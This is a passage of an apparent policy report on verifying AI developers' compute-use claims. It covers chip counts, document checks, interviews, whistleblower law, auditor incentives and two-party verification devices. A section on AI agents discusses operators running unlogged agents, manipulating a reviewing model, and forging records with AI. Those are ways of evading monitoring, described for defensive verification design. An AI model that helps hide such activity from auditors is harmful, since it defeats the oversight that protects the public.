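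In 1992, physical evidence exposed a false declaration by North Korea. The country had told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but samples that inspectors took at the plant pointed to several operations. One form of plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the ratio of the two shows when each batch was separated. American satellite images also showed two places that seemed to hold undeclared waste, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors could not establish how much plutonium was missing, but they had physical evidence that North Korea could not alter. For chips, the closest equivalent to such evidence is probably a foreign maker's delivery record.

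Chemical inspectors were less successful in Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014. Inspectors had doubts about the declaration but could not resolve them. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens in the town of Khan Shaykhun. That October, a joint investigation by the United Nations and the chemical-weapons inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible, which the government denied. Inspectors had accounted for all the chemicals Syria declared, but the attack showed that the declaration was incomplete.

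Governments can also limit an agreement to what they can check. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the talks that led to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on inspections, which offered opportunities for spying. The treaty therefore left out underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly cover only sites large enough for outsiders to detect, though this would leave smaller sites unrestricted.

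### Whether a hidden project could matter

Parshall's figures suggest that a leading-edge project would be hard to hide. Completing a run of 10^27 operations in two years takes about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that much, and all are in heavily documented industries.

But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a project needs. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, the project would need about 6,700 chips instead of 20,000 after one year and 740 after three, and it would drop below the satellites' threshold of 10,000 chips in less than eight months. Rahman assumes that a treaty restricting research would slow the improvement in algorithms to 50% a year, which would delay that point to about 20 months. Such a treaty would need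 its own checks, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidates, some of them for finding covert projects.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the sceptical position to Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper warns that if training keeps spreading out, the physical signs of a large run could disappear within a decade.

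How much a hidden project matters also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under Claim B, the developer can use the equivalent of 58,800 of its declared chips for capabilities work, so 6,000 hidden chips would add about a tenth to that capacity. Under a complete ban, 6,000 hidden chips could put their owner ahead of everyone else.

Counting chips is more robust than searching for buildings, because a chip has a serial number however small the site is. But the count has to become more accurate as algorithms improve. If the number of operations needed keeps falling threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. The 3,900 chips within the reconciliation's margin of error could then perform the whole run in two weeks.

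## Get evidence from staff, documents and site visits

If an operator has hidden some of the chips that a count leaves unaccounted for, the people who bought them, installed them and decided what to run on them know things that no instrument measures. An engineer may remember a manager asking the team to describe borderline jobs as safety research, which could make Claim B false without leaving a trace in the log. A technician may know about a building that the log omits.

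Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes within a year, while most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of research. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies as three of six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. But they consider the reliability of all three unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

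### Documents that outsiders can confirm

To check the log entry that assigns 6,000 chip-hours on 3 March to safety research, an auditor could ask to see the request for computing time, that week's code changes and the notes of the meeting that approved the job. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that operators keep such records and hand over a selection on request. It notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so real projects often leave a paper trail. Operators would probably accept document requests more readily than site visits, but documents are weaker evidence.

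The operator can forge documents. An AI model can write a month of consistent meeting notes in minutes, so agreement among the operator's own papers is no longer strong evidence. The auditor should look for documents that an outsider also holds, such as a supplier's invoices, a utility's bills or a university's emails about a joint project. The outsider must send its copy directly to the auditor, because the operator could forge that too.

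The matching should run in both directions. Looking for an invoice for each entry in the operator's ledger exposes invented purchases, while looking for a ledger entry for each purchase on the supplier's list exposes those the operator left out. The second check matters more when the operator is suspected of hiding chips. Neither check works if the supplier is helping the operator deceive.

Meeting notes usually have no outside copy, so the auditor can collect hashes of them each week, as it does for logs, to detect notes written after a request. An operator could still forge notes every week from the start, but it would have to do so before knowing what the auditor will ask about. Delay gives the operator time to forge or discard documents. The auditor should therefore agree on a deadline with the operator, choose documents from an index the operator has already handed over, and count missing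 documents against the operator.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. US law similarly requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports. The paper concedes that signed statements would not stop a highly competent adversary. But they do give each signatory a personal reason to ask what colleagues are working on.

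### Interviews without the employer in the room

An operator that nominates the interviewees can send people who know nothing or who have rehearsed, so the auditor should choose interviewees from payroll records, door-access logs and the names on research papers. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether the people who turn up really do the job, for example by looking at their publications and asking about things someone in that role should know.

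Suppose 25 of a company's 500 staff know that the reported share is false, and the auditor interviews 30 staff at random. The auditor has about a 79% chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. If half of those who know would lie convincingly, the chance that the auditor learns anything from them falls to about 53%.

The auditor can make lying harder by questioning team members separately and at the same time, so that they cannot compare notes. Coached staff can agree on the main story, but they will find it difficult to agree on every detail an auditor might raise, such as which experiment failed first or who wanted to stop it. Honest people misremember details too, so a contradiction is a reason to ask more questions.

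Interviews can also catch a false record when the interviewee doesn't know anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees what the operator has declared about their work and asking whether it is correct. The engineer who ran the job on 3 March might see it declared as "safety research" and explain that it was an attempt to make training faster. To protect trade secrets, the declarations would stay on a computer guarded by both the operator and the verifier. Representatives of both would supervise its use without seeing the screen, so the employee could answer without the employer watching.

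Staff also need protection after interviews. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviewing them at neutral locations, with guarantees of safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview, to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. That is sensible when the suspect is a company, but when it is the state itself, the party the researcher has most reason to fear would be overseeing the interview.

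Lie detectors offer little help. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better ones because governments could abuse them.

### Visits and how much notice to give

A visit reveals less when the operator has more time to prepare. In an hour, an operator can stop a job and send people home. In a day, it can also delete files, remove disks and rehearse answers. In a month, it can move servers and fake records for the ones that remain. It can't easily move the building's power supply or cooling, so even a visit announced long in advance may show that a site could run far more chips than the operator declared.

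The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility in any member state at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no state has ever used this right, so it is unclear how well it would work against a government determined to obstruct it. The paper suggests similar powers for AI, possibly with approval from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Short notice would limit the damage from a tip-off.

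The two sides should agree long before any visit which rooms and computers the inspectors may examine, whether they may choose whom to speak to, and whether they may bring their own instruments. Otherwise the operator can argue about these points at the gate while staff remove evidence inside. The agreement can also let inspectors watch the exits during a dispute and treat a refusal of access as a failed check.

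Some things have to be arranged before a site visit, such as safety training and ways to conceal unrelated secrets. These arrangements need not reveal the date or the site if the operator approves a pool of inspectors once a year. Agreeing on the questions in advance, as METR accepted at OpenAI, is riskier because a malicious operator could prepare its answers.

Inspectors who work on site all year can inspect without advance notice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident inspectors cost more than occasional visitors and may grow close to the people they watch. Baker and colleagues also note that nuclear inspectors check a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

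A site visit reveals more about what is in a building than about what happened there, because a chip looks the same whether the operator used it for customer service or training last week.

### Whistleblowers and a safe way to reach the verifier

Whistleblowers, unlike interviewees, come forward without being asked. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half first raised the matter internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it externally. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. The sample contains only successful reports, mostly famous ones, so we can't tell from it how many witnesses stay silent.

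The reporting channel must work even if the operator is watching its staff. Baker and colleagues explain that encrypted messaging does not protect someone whose employer has cameras in the office or has tampered with their laptop. They propose that the operator regularly send its relevant staff to a building secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay equally long, so the operator could not tell who had reported something. Sending all employees would be impractical at a large supplier such as the chip maker TSMC, which has around 100,000.

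A verifier needs to know that an anonymous source works for the operator. A lawyer can check the person's employment papers and pass on the report without the name. Alternatively, if all 500 employees have signing keys, one of them can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their key is on the staff list without revealing which key it is. Neither method protects the source's identity if the report describes a meeting that only four people attended.

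Money can make up for some of the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects using their information. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI, where people may give up very well-paid careers, unless the penalties are large enough that a smaller share would suffice. The reward must stay below the penalty, or an employee and employer could break the rule together and share the profit. Rewards are more delicate between states, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, warns that they may look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

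Rewards also attract false reports. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. True tips can go unrewarded, so these figures do not measure how many tips were false, but they show how much sorting a verifier may have to do.

Even a low rate of false reports matters in a large company. Suppose each of 500 employees has a 0.1% chance per year of making a mistaken or malicious report. About 39% of honest companies would then face at least one such report a year. If 10% of operators are malicious and nearly all of those have a genuine whistleblower, only about 22% of operators with a report against them are malicious. A report is therefore most useful when it includes a specific place for the verifier to look, such as a log entry or an address. Baker and colleagues suggest paying for a report only when the verifier can confirm the allegation independently.

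### What the law protects in late 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some reports better than others. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a violation of the law to the authorities. Violations include a large developer's false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk and failures to follow its own published safety framework. But only staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must also be catastrophic, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

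SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages. Under the text published by FindLaw, such lawsuits are easier to win because once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is of limited use if the people in charge ordered the violation.

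If the developer puts Claim B's 18% figure in its safety framework, as Dean and Larsen propose, these rules would probably protect an employee who reports that the true share is 30%. It is less clear whether they would protect the employee if the figure appears only in a private contract.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, runs an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says it is open to people with a professional connection to the providers of such models. Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines as seven working days for confirming receipt and normally three months for feedback on any action.

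Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered reports of AI Act violations. It protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be late in applying it. The main gap is geographical, because protection from retaliation applies to people whose contracts are under EU law, according to AIWI, an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers. An engineer with a Californian contract could use the reporting channel but could not count on the directive's protection. The AI Office gained formal powers to investigate on the same date, although WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start by holding technical discussions with the company.

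The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill from US Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill offers no reward for reporting and creates no office to receive reports.

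The whistleblower bill was still in committee in June 2026 (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported in August that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections.

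SB 53 and the Grassley bill protect staff who report to public authorities or to people inside the company with power to act, but neither lists private auditors or foreign governments. A private auditor should therefore get the operator's written promise that staff may speak freely, and should tell staff which public authority they can also approach. In New York, for example, staff can complain anonymously through the attorney general's portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

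### How long a secret might hold

If N people know about a violation, and each has an independent probability r of exposing it within a year, the chance that the secret lasts the year is

(1 - r)^N

Nobody has measured r for AI companies, so the table uses two illustrative values.

| People who know | Secret holds for a year at r = 0.1% | Secret holds for a year at r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% |
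| 50 | 95% | 61% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 85 listed core contributors for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. A hidden data centre would add builders, suppliers and accountants.

A verifier can also use the formula to calculate how much a year without a credible report should lower its suspicion of an operator. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 operators are malicious, so the probability that any one of them is malicious starts at 10%. If r is 1% and 50 people at each malicious operator know about the wrongdoing, a year without a credible report lowers that probability to 6.3%. If 500 people know, it falls to 0.07%.

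That last figure is far too optimistic, because people at the same company do not decide independently, and shared loyalty can keep them all quiet however many there are. Suppose half of all malicious operators have completely loyal staff, while at the other half each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance that a person reports is still 1%. But with 500 people who know, the chance that nobody reports rises from 0.7% to 50%, and an operator whose staff report nothing has a 5.3% chance of being malicious.

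Fear has a similar effect, since everyone sees what happens to the first person who complains. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the company backed down after press coverage. Colleagues who watched such a dispute could have become more cautious or more willing to speak, but their decisions would be linked in either case.

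The operator can also divide the work so that 500 people contribute but only ten, chosen for their loyalty, understand its purpose. Some useful research needs no more people than that, and little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power to develop. Testing such methods at scale takes far more chips, and more people are likely to notice it.

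### When AI agents replace the witnesses

AI agents already do much of the work at leading laboratories, and each task they take over can remove a human witness. If r is 1% and agents cut the number of people who know about a violation from 50 to five, the chance that it stays secret for a year rises from 61% to 95%. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including senior managers, data-centre maintenance staff and the people who oversee the AI systems. But managers may have ordered the violation, and maintenance staff may not know what the machines are doing.

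AI agents usually leave more records than people, who can agree over lunch to mislabel a job. Agents generally have to exchange text, which the operator can store. An auditor's AI system could read all of that text, or all of the company's code, and report only suspected violations, so no outsider would see the trade secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that monitoring AI systems this closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. It also notes that it is difficult to confirm that the review happens every time and to prevent anyone from manipulating the reviewing model.

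The operator still controls these logs. It can leave some agents out or run a second set of agents elsewhere, and the unlogged agents will not approach a journalist as a human employee might. Regular hashes and traffic recordings help here, as they do with job logs, but only at known sites.

Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI engineering agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An operator could skip or remove that training, but whoever made that decision could report it. This protection would be weak if only two or three executives were involved. An auditor that questions an agent directly can't treat its answers as independent testimony, because the operator controls the agent's training, instructions and memory.

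## Choose and pay the auditor

An auditor who wants to please the operator can defeat a well-designed check without forging anything. The auditor can accept a weak explanation for a mislabelled job, interview only the people the operator suggests, or leave an unfavorable result out of the report.

If operators can choose their auditor, a single auditor who passes everyone can make a pass nearly uninformative. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of being malicious, and an honest auditor passes 98% of honest operators and 5% of malicious ones. Of 50 auditors, 49 are honest and one passes everyone. If someone assigns the auditor at random, a malicious operator passes about 7% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability that an operator is malicious from 10% to 0.8%. If operators choose, every malicious one can hire the lenient auditor, and the probability after a pass is still about 10%.

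### How an operator can influence its auditor

| Point of influence | What the operator can do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hire an auditor known to be lenient | Someone else assigns the auditor |
| Fee | Pay too little for real tests, or withhold the last instalment | A shared fund pays a fixed fee that covers the work |
| Scope | Limit the audit to subjects where it will pass | The auditor can widen the scope and must report what it left out |
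| Access | Refuse or delay requests | Deadlines, with refusals counting against the operator |
| Review of the draft | Press for softer wording | The auditor records every change requested |
| Future work | Hint at a renewal, a consulting contract or a job | Fixed terms, no consulting, and a waiting period before job moves |
| Pressure on individuals, if the operator is a state | Threaten someone's visa, licence or relatives | Teams from several countries, with legal immunity |

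Some of this influence has a legitimate purpose. Companies need to see a draft, for example, because auditors make factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies comment at fixed points, but would record the comments and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. The auditor could also give an independent party a hash of the draft before the operator sees it, so that no one can later pass off a softened version as the original.

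An auditor that takes no money can still depend on the operator. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its next model, so they may hesitate to publish findings that would end that cooperation. METR also accepted narrow limits on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Gujarat experiment

The most detailed evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

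From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a certified private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits. Under the rules, an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

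The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
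4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

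| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

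Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues reduced the influence of the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the pollution limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained above the limit.

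The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors by accuracy, because the pollution they reported under the new system jumped when that payment began. But the researchers did not randomise its introduction, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could cancel the effect of a higher fee by paying its auditor on the side, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the measurements.

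### Applying the design to AI

Repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy, because two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instrument but may honestly disagree about whether a computing job was capabilities work. For Claim B, a second team could re-examine a random fifth of the 150 jobs that the auditor drew from the log. If the auditor had let five mislabelled jobs through, the second team would have a 68% chance of re-examining at least one of them. One missed job proves little, so the team should compare the auditor's miss rate with that of other auditors.

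Auditors' pay should depend on whether their findings agree with the second team's, as in Gujarat. Paying them for each violation they find would reward false accusations. The second team also needs to be independent of the audit market. The Gujarat colleges held a different class of licence and never competed for these plants' business. For AI, university researchers or a government institute might serve as the second team.

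Verifiers could also look for results that cluster just below a limit, as the auditors' readings did in Gujarat. If six companies all reported capabilities shares of 18% to 20% under a 20% cap, that would justify a closer check but would not prove fraud, because an honest company also has reason to use most of its allowance. Duflo and colleagues could rule out this explanation only because the repeat readings did not cluster in the same way.

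A more truthful report must also reach someone who can act on it, as Gujarat's regulator could. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute arose over Delve, a start-up that sells compliance evidence. It offered AI agents that would collect evidence from a client's computer systems and replace much of the manual work of an audit. Delve reportedly had more than 1,000 clients, and investors had valued it at $300 million.

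On 18 March an anonymous account called Deepdelver alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of tests and processes and misled hundreds of clients into believing that they were compliant. It also alleged that people filled in standard templates while Delve presented the work as automated. *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* (Curry, 2026) reported on 27 March that Delve had halted product demonstrations during an internal investigation, and that the investment firm Insight Partners had removed a public post about its stake. Neither action shows whether the allegations are true.

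If they are true, the operators were among the victims. A client could have sincerely told its customers that it was compliant, based on evidence its supplier had made up. The verifier therefore has to consider that the supplier, as well as the operator, may be dishonest. A customer relying on a certificate can ask for the original records behind a few randomly chosen items and confirm them with whoever runs the system they came from. A verifier that receives many reports from one supplier can also compare them, since identical wording about very different companies suggests that nobody examined each company individually.

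### The auditors due by 31 December

Leading AI companies are about to hire auditors under a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

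On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns. The companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance with the accord.

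Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably also chooses and pays that auditor. The commitments Stan lists include no rule on what the auditor may see and no deadline for the audit. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Gujarat's old system also let plants choose and pay their auditors, but the reports went to a regulator that could close a plant.

The audit will also be narrower than Claim A or B, because it will cover only whether a company's controls work. The companies are due to settle their minimum standards for those controls a month after hiring the auditors. If none of a company's controls dealt with how it divides its computing, the company could pass even though Claim B was false.

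The arrangement could still help when the board is being deceived, because an auditor who can report directly to independent directors might expose staff who mislead executives, or executives who mislead the board. It protects outsiders much less if the directors are willing to overlook a violation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The accord itself acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

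### Rules for independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter terms, under which lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other fields typically set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but it may have to be higher for AI audits because there are so few leading AI companies. People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would have to wait before working on an audit.

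An auditor's fee would never depend on its findings, but the auditor could still want to please the company in order to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers could pay, or customers in high-stakes industries, or a fund run by a regulator or financed by an industry levy. Insurers have a particular interest in accurate results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The paper recommends more research instead of choosing a model, but calls for progress by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire their auditors.

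A small levy could be enough. In an industry with $100 billion in annual revenue, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, enough to employ 200 auditors at $500,000 each. If the fund's managers also assigned the auditors, the scheme would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat design.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of firms that do poor work. Several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or the industry to control the body.

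### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The operator would then have no say in who examines it and no fee to withhold. Brundage and colleagues also discuss embedded auditors, who would see at least as much as ordinary employees. They note that American regulators already embed staff in banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, much as resident inspectors are stationed at nuclear plants.

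Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check the log behind Claim B, since they could see jobs as they run instead of reading descriptions afterwards. But they work beside the company's staff every day and may hope for a much better-paid job there. Rotation and waiting periods reduce this problem, but they also mean losing people who know the company well.

Government evaluators also have political superiors, who might want a favoured company to pass or a critic to fail. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which the US government uses to test AI models, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This isn't evidence that anyone changed a test result, but it shows why a law should specify who can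 give evaluators instructions, remove them or hold back their findings.

For a treaty, even a well-protected national evaluator is not enough. If an American official certifies an American laboratory, a rival state has to trust the American government, which may be the party it suspects. Private auditors under Brundage and colleagues' rules would be more independent of the government but would lack its legal powers. The two could be combined, with government evaluators inside the company and an outside auditor, paid from a common fund, who repeats a sample of their work. The operator, or the state behind it, would then have to influence more people to get a false certification.

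### Leaks, cost and scarce expertise

Operators worry that auditors will leak model weights, security plans or research methods, and the risk grows when rival companies use the same auditor. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", who see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, along with background checks, penalties for leaks, monitored laptops and work on the company's premises. An operator could also divide its secrets among several auditors, so that none learns everything.

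Each of these measures can also help a malicious operator. The operator can use a monitored laptop to see what the auditor is looking for, so a third party that both sides accept should supply the equipment. If one auditor sees the computing log and another sees the staff records, nobody may notice that a supposed safety project employs only capabilities researchers. At least one lead auditor should therefore be able to compare evidence from all parts of the audit.

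Cost is a more serious objection to auditing small developers than large ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a start-up might abandon a product because it can't afford even a basic audit. They propose matching the depth of an audit to the risk and the assurance required, and automating repetitive checks. Public money or a levy based on revenue could also pay for the smallest companies' audits.

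Experts are harder to hire quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Assigning auditors at random is difficult with so few candidates, because conflicts of interest might rule out all but one of the teams qualified to test for a particular danger.

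The paper proposes training academic researchers, accrediting specialists and letting a lead auditor subcontract work to them. Former employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks without leading an audit. Some qualified firms may also avoid auditing because they fear that a company that dislikes their findings will sue them. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors limited legal protection if they follow accepted standards, while making sure that someone remains liable for any harm.

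### When the operator distrusts the verifier

The verifier may also be dishonest. A rival state could use inspections to steal a model, and a competitor's ally could invent a violation. An honest operator therefore has good reasons to refuse a sealed box that the verifier wants to install in its data centre, just as the verifier has to distrust a box supplied by the operator.

Duplicate equipment could let the operator check for tampering. The verifier could bring ten identical devices, one to be used and nine for the operator to take apart. If the verifier has tampered with one device, there is a 90% chance that it will be among the nine, and if it has tampered with two or more, at least one is certain to be. This protects the operator only if its engineers can recognise the tampering, which may be very hard inside a modern chip. Published designs and simpler components would make tampering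 easier to recognise.

Neither side should be able to choose which device is used. Each side can secretly pick a number from 0 to 9 and give the other a commitment to it. They then reveal both numbers and add them, and the last digit of the sum identifies the device. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's. A side that refuses to reveal its number forfeits the draw.

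The chosen device still needs protection once it is running. Both sides can seal it and keep it in a room that neither can enter alone. The operator will not want it to leave the building after it has handled secrets, so the two sides may have to destroy it together.

For important measurements, each side could instead supply its own device. Both devices would receive the same data inside a shielded room and calculate the same agreed result, such as whether the capabilities share is below 20%. A comparator that both sides have inspected would release the answer only if the two devices agree. The operator's device then can't produce a false pass alone, and the verifier's device can't hide stolen data in the answer. One yes-or-no answer every two weeks amounts to 26 bits a year, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up trillions of bits. (The time at which an answer appears could carry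 a little more information, so the release times should be fixed in advance.)

The verifier might also try to send commands into the data centre. Brundage and colleagues suggest preventing this with a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel only one way. It could send out a small amount of agreed information, such as a signal that the machines are still running an audited model, without letting outsiders send anything in.

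These arrangements don't confirm that the data entering the devices is genuine, so the verifier still needs the taps, counts and inspections that connect the data to real machines. They also let either side block a result by making its own device disagree. A mismatch doesn't show which side caused it or whether it was deliberate. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand to keep the original data, replace both devices and repeat the calculation before either accuses the other of cheating.

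## Decide what the evidence supports and what follows a failure

Repeating a disputed calculation can settle the result of one check. But a verifier usually has results from several checks, such as a log sample, a chip count and interviews, and must combine them into one decision about the claim.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose three checks look for the same violation, and each misses it 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of the time, or 2.7%. But suppose all three rely on one signing key, and there is a 10% chance that the operator has stolen the key and can fool every check. The chance of missing the violation is then

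0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 = 12.4%

A fourth check that relies on the same key lowers this only to 10.7%, and adding more such checks can't bring it below 10%. An equally good fourth check that doesn't rely on the key lowers it to 3.7%.

False alarms add up too. If an honest operator fails each of three checks 2% of the time, it fails at least one of them 5.9% of the time. A verifier that acts only when at least two checks fail cuts this to about 0.1%, but then misses 22% of violations instead of 2.7%. It can keep both false accusations and missed violations low by investigating after one failure and accusing the operator only if a second check fails or the investigation finds evidence of a violation.

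To look for shared weaknesses, the verifier can write down what each check relies on. For Claim B the list might be:

| Check | Where the data comes from | Key or device it trusts | Who could spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
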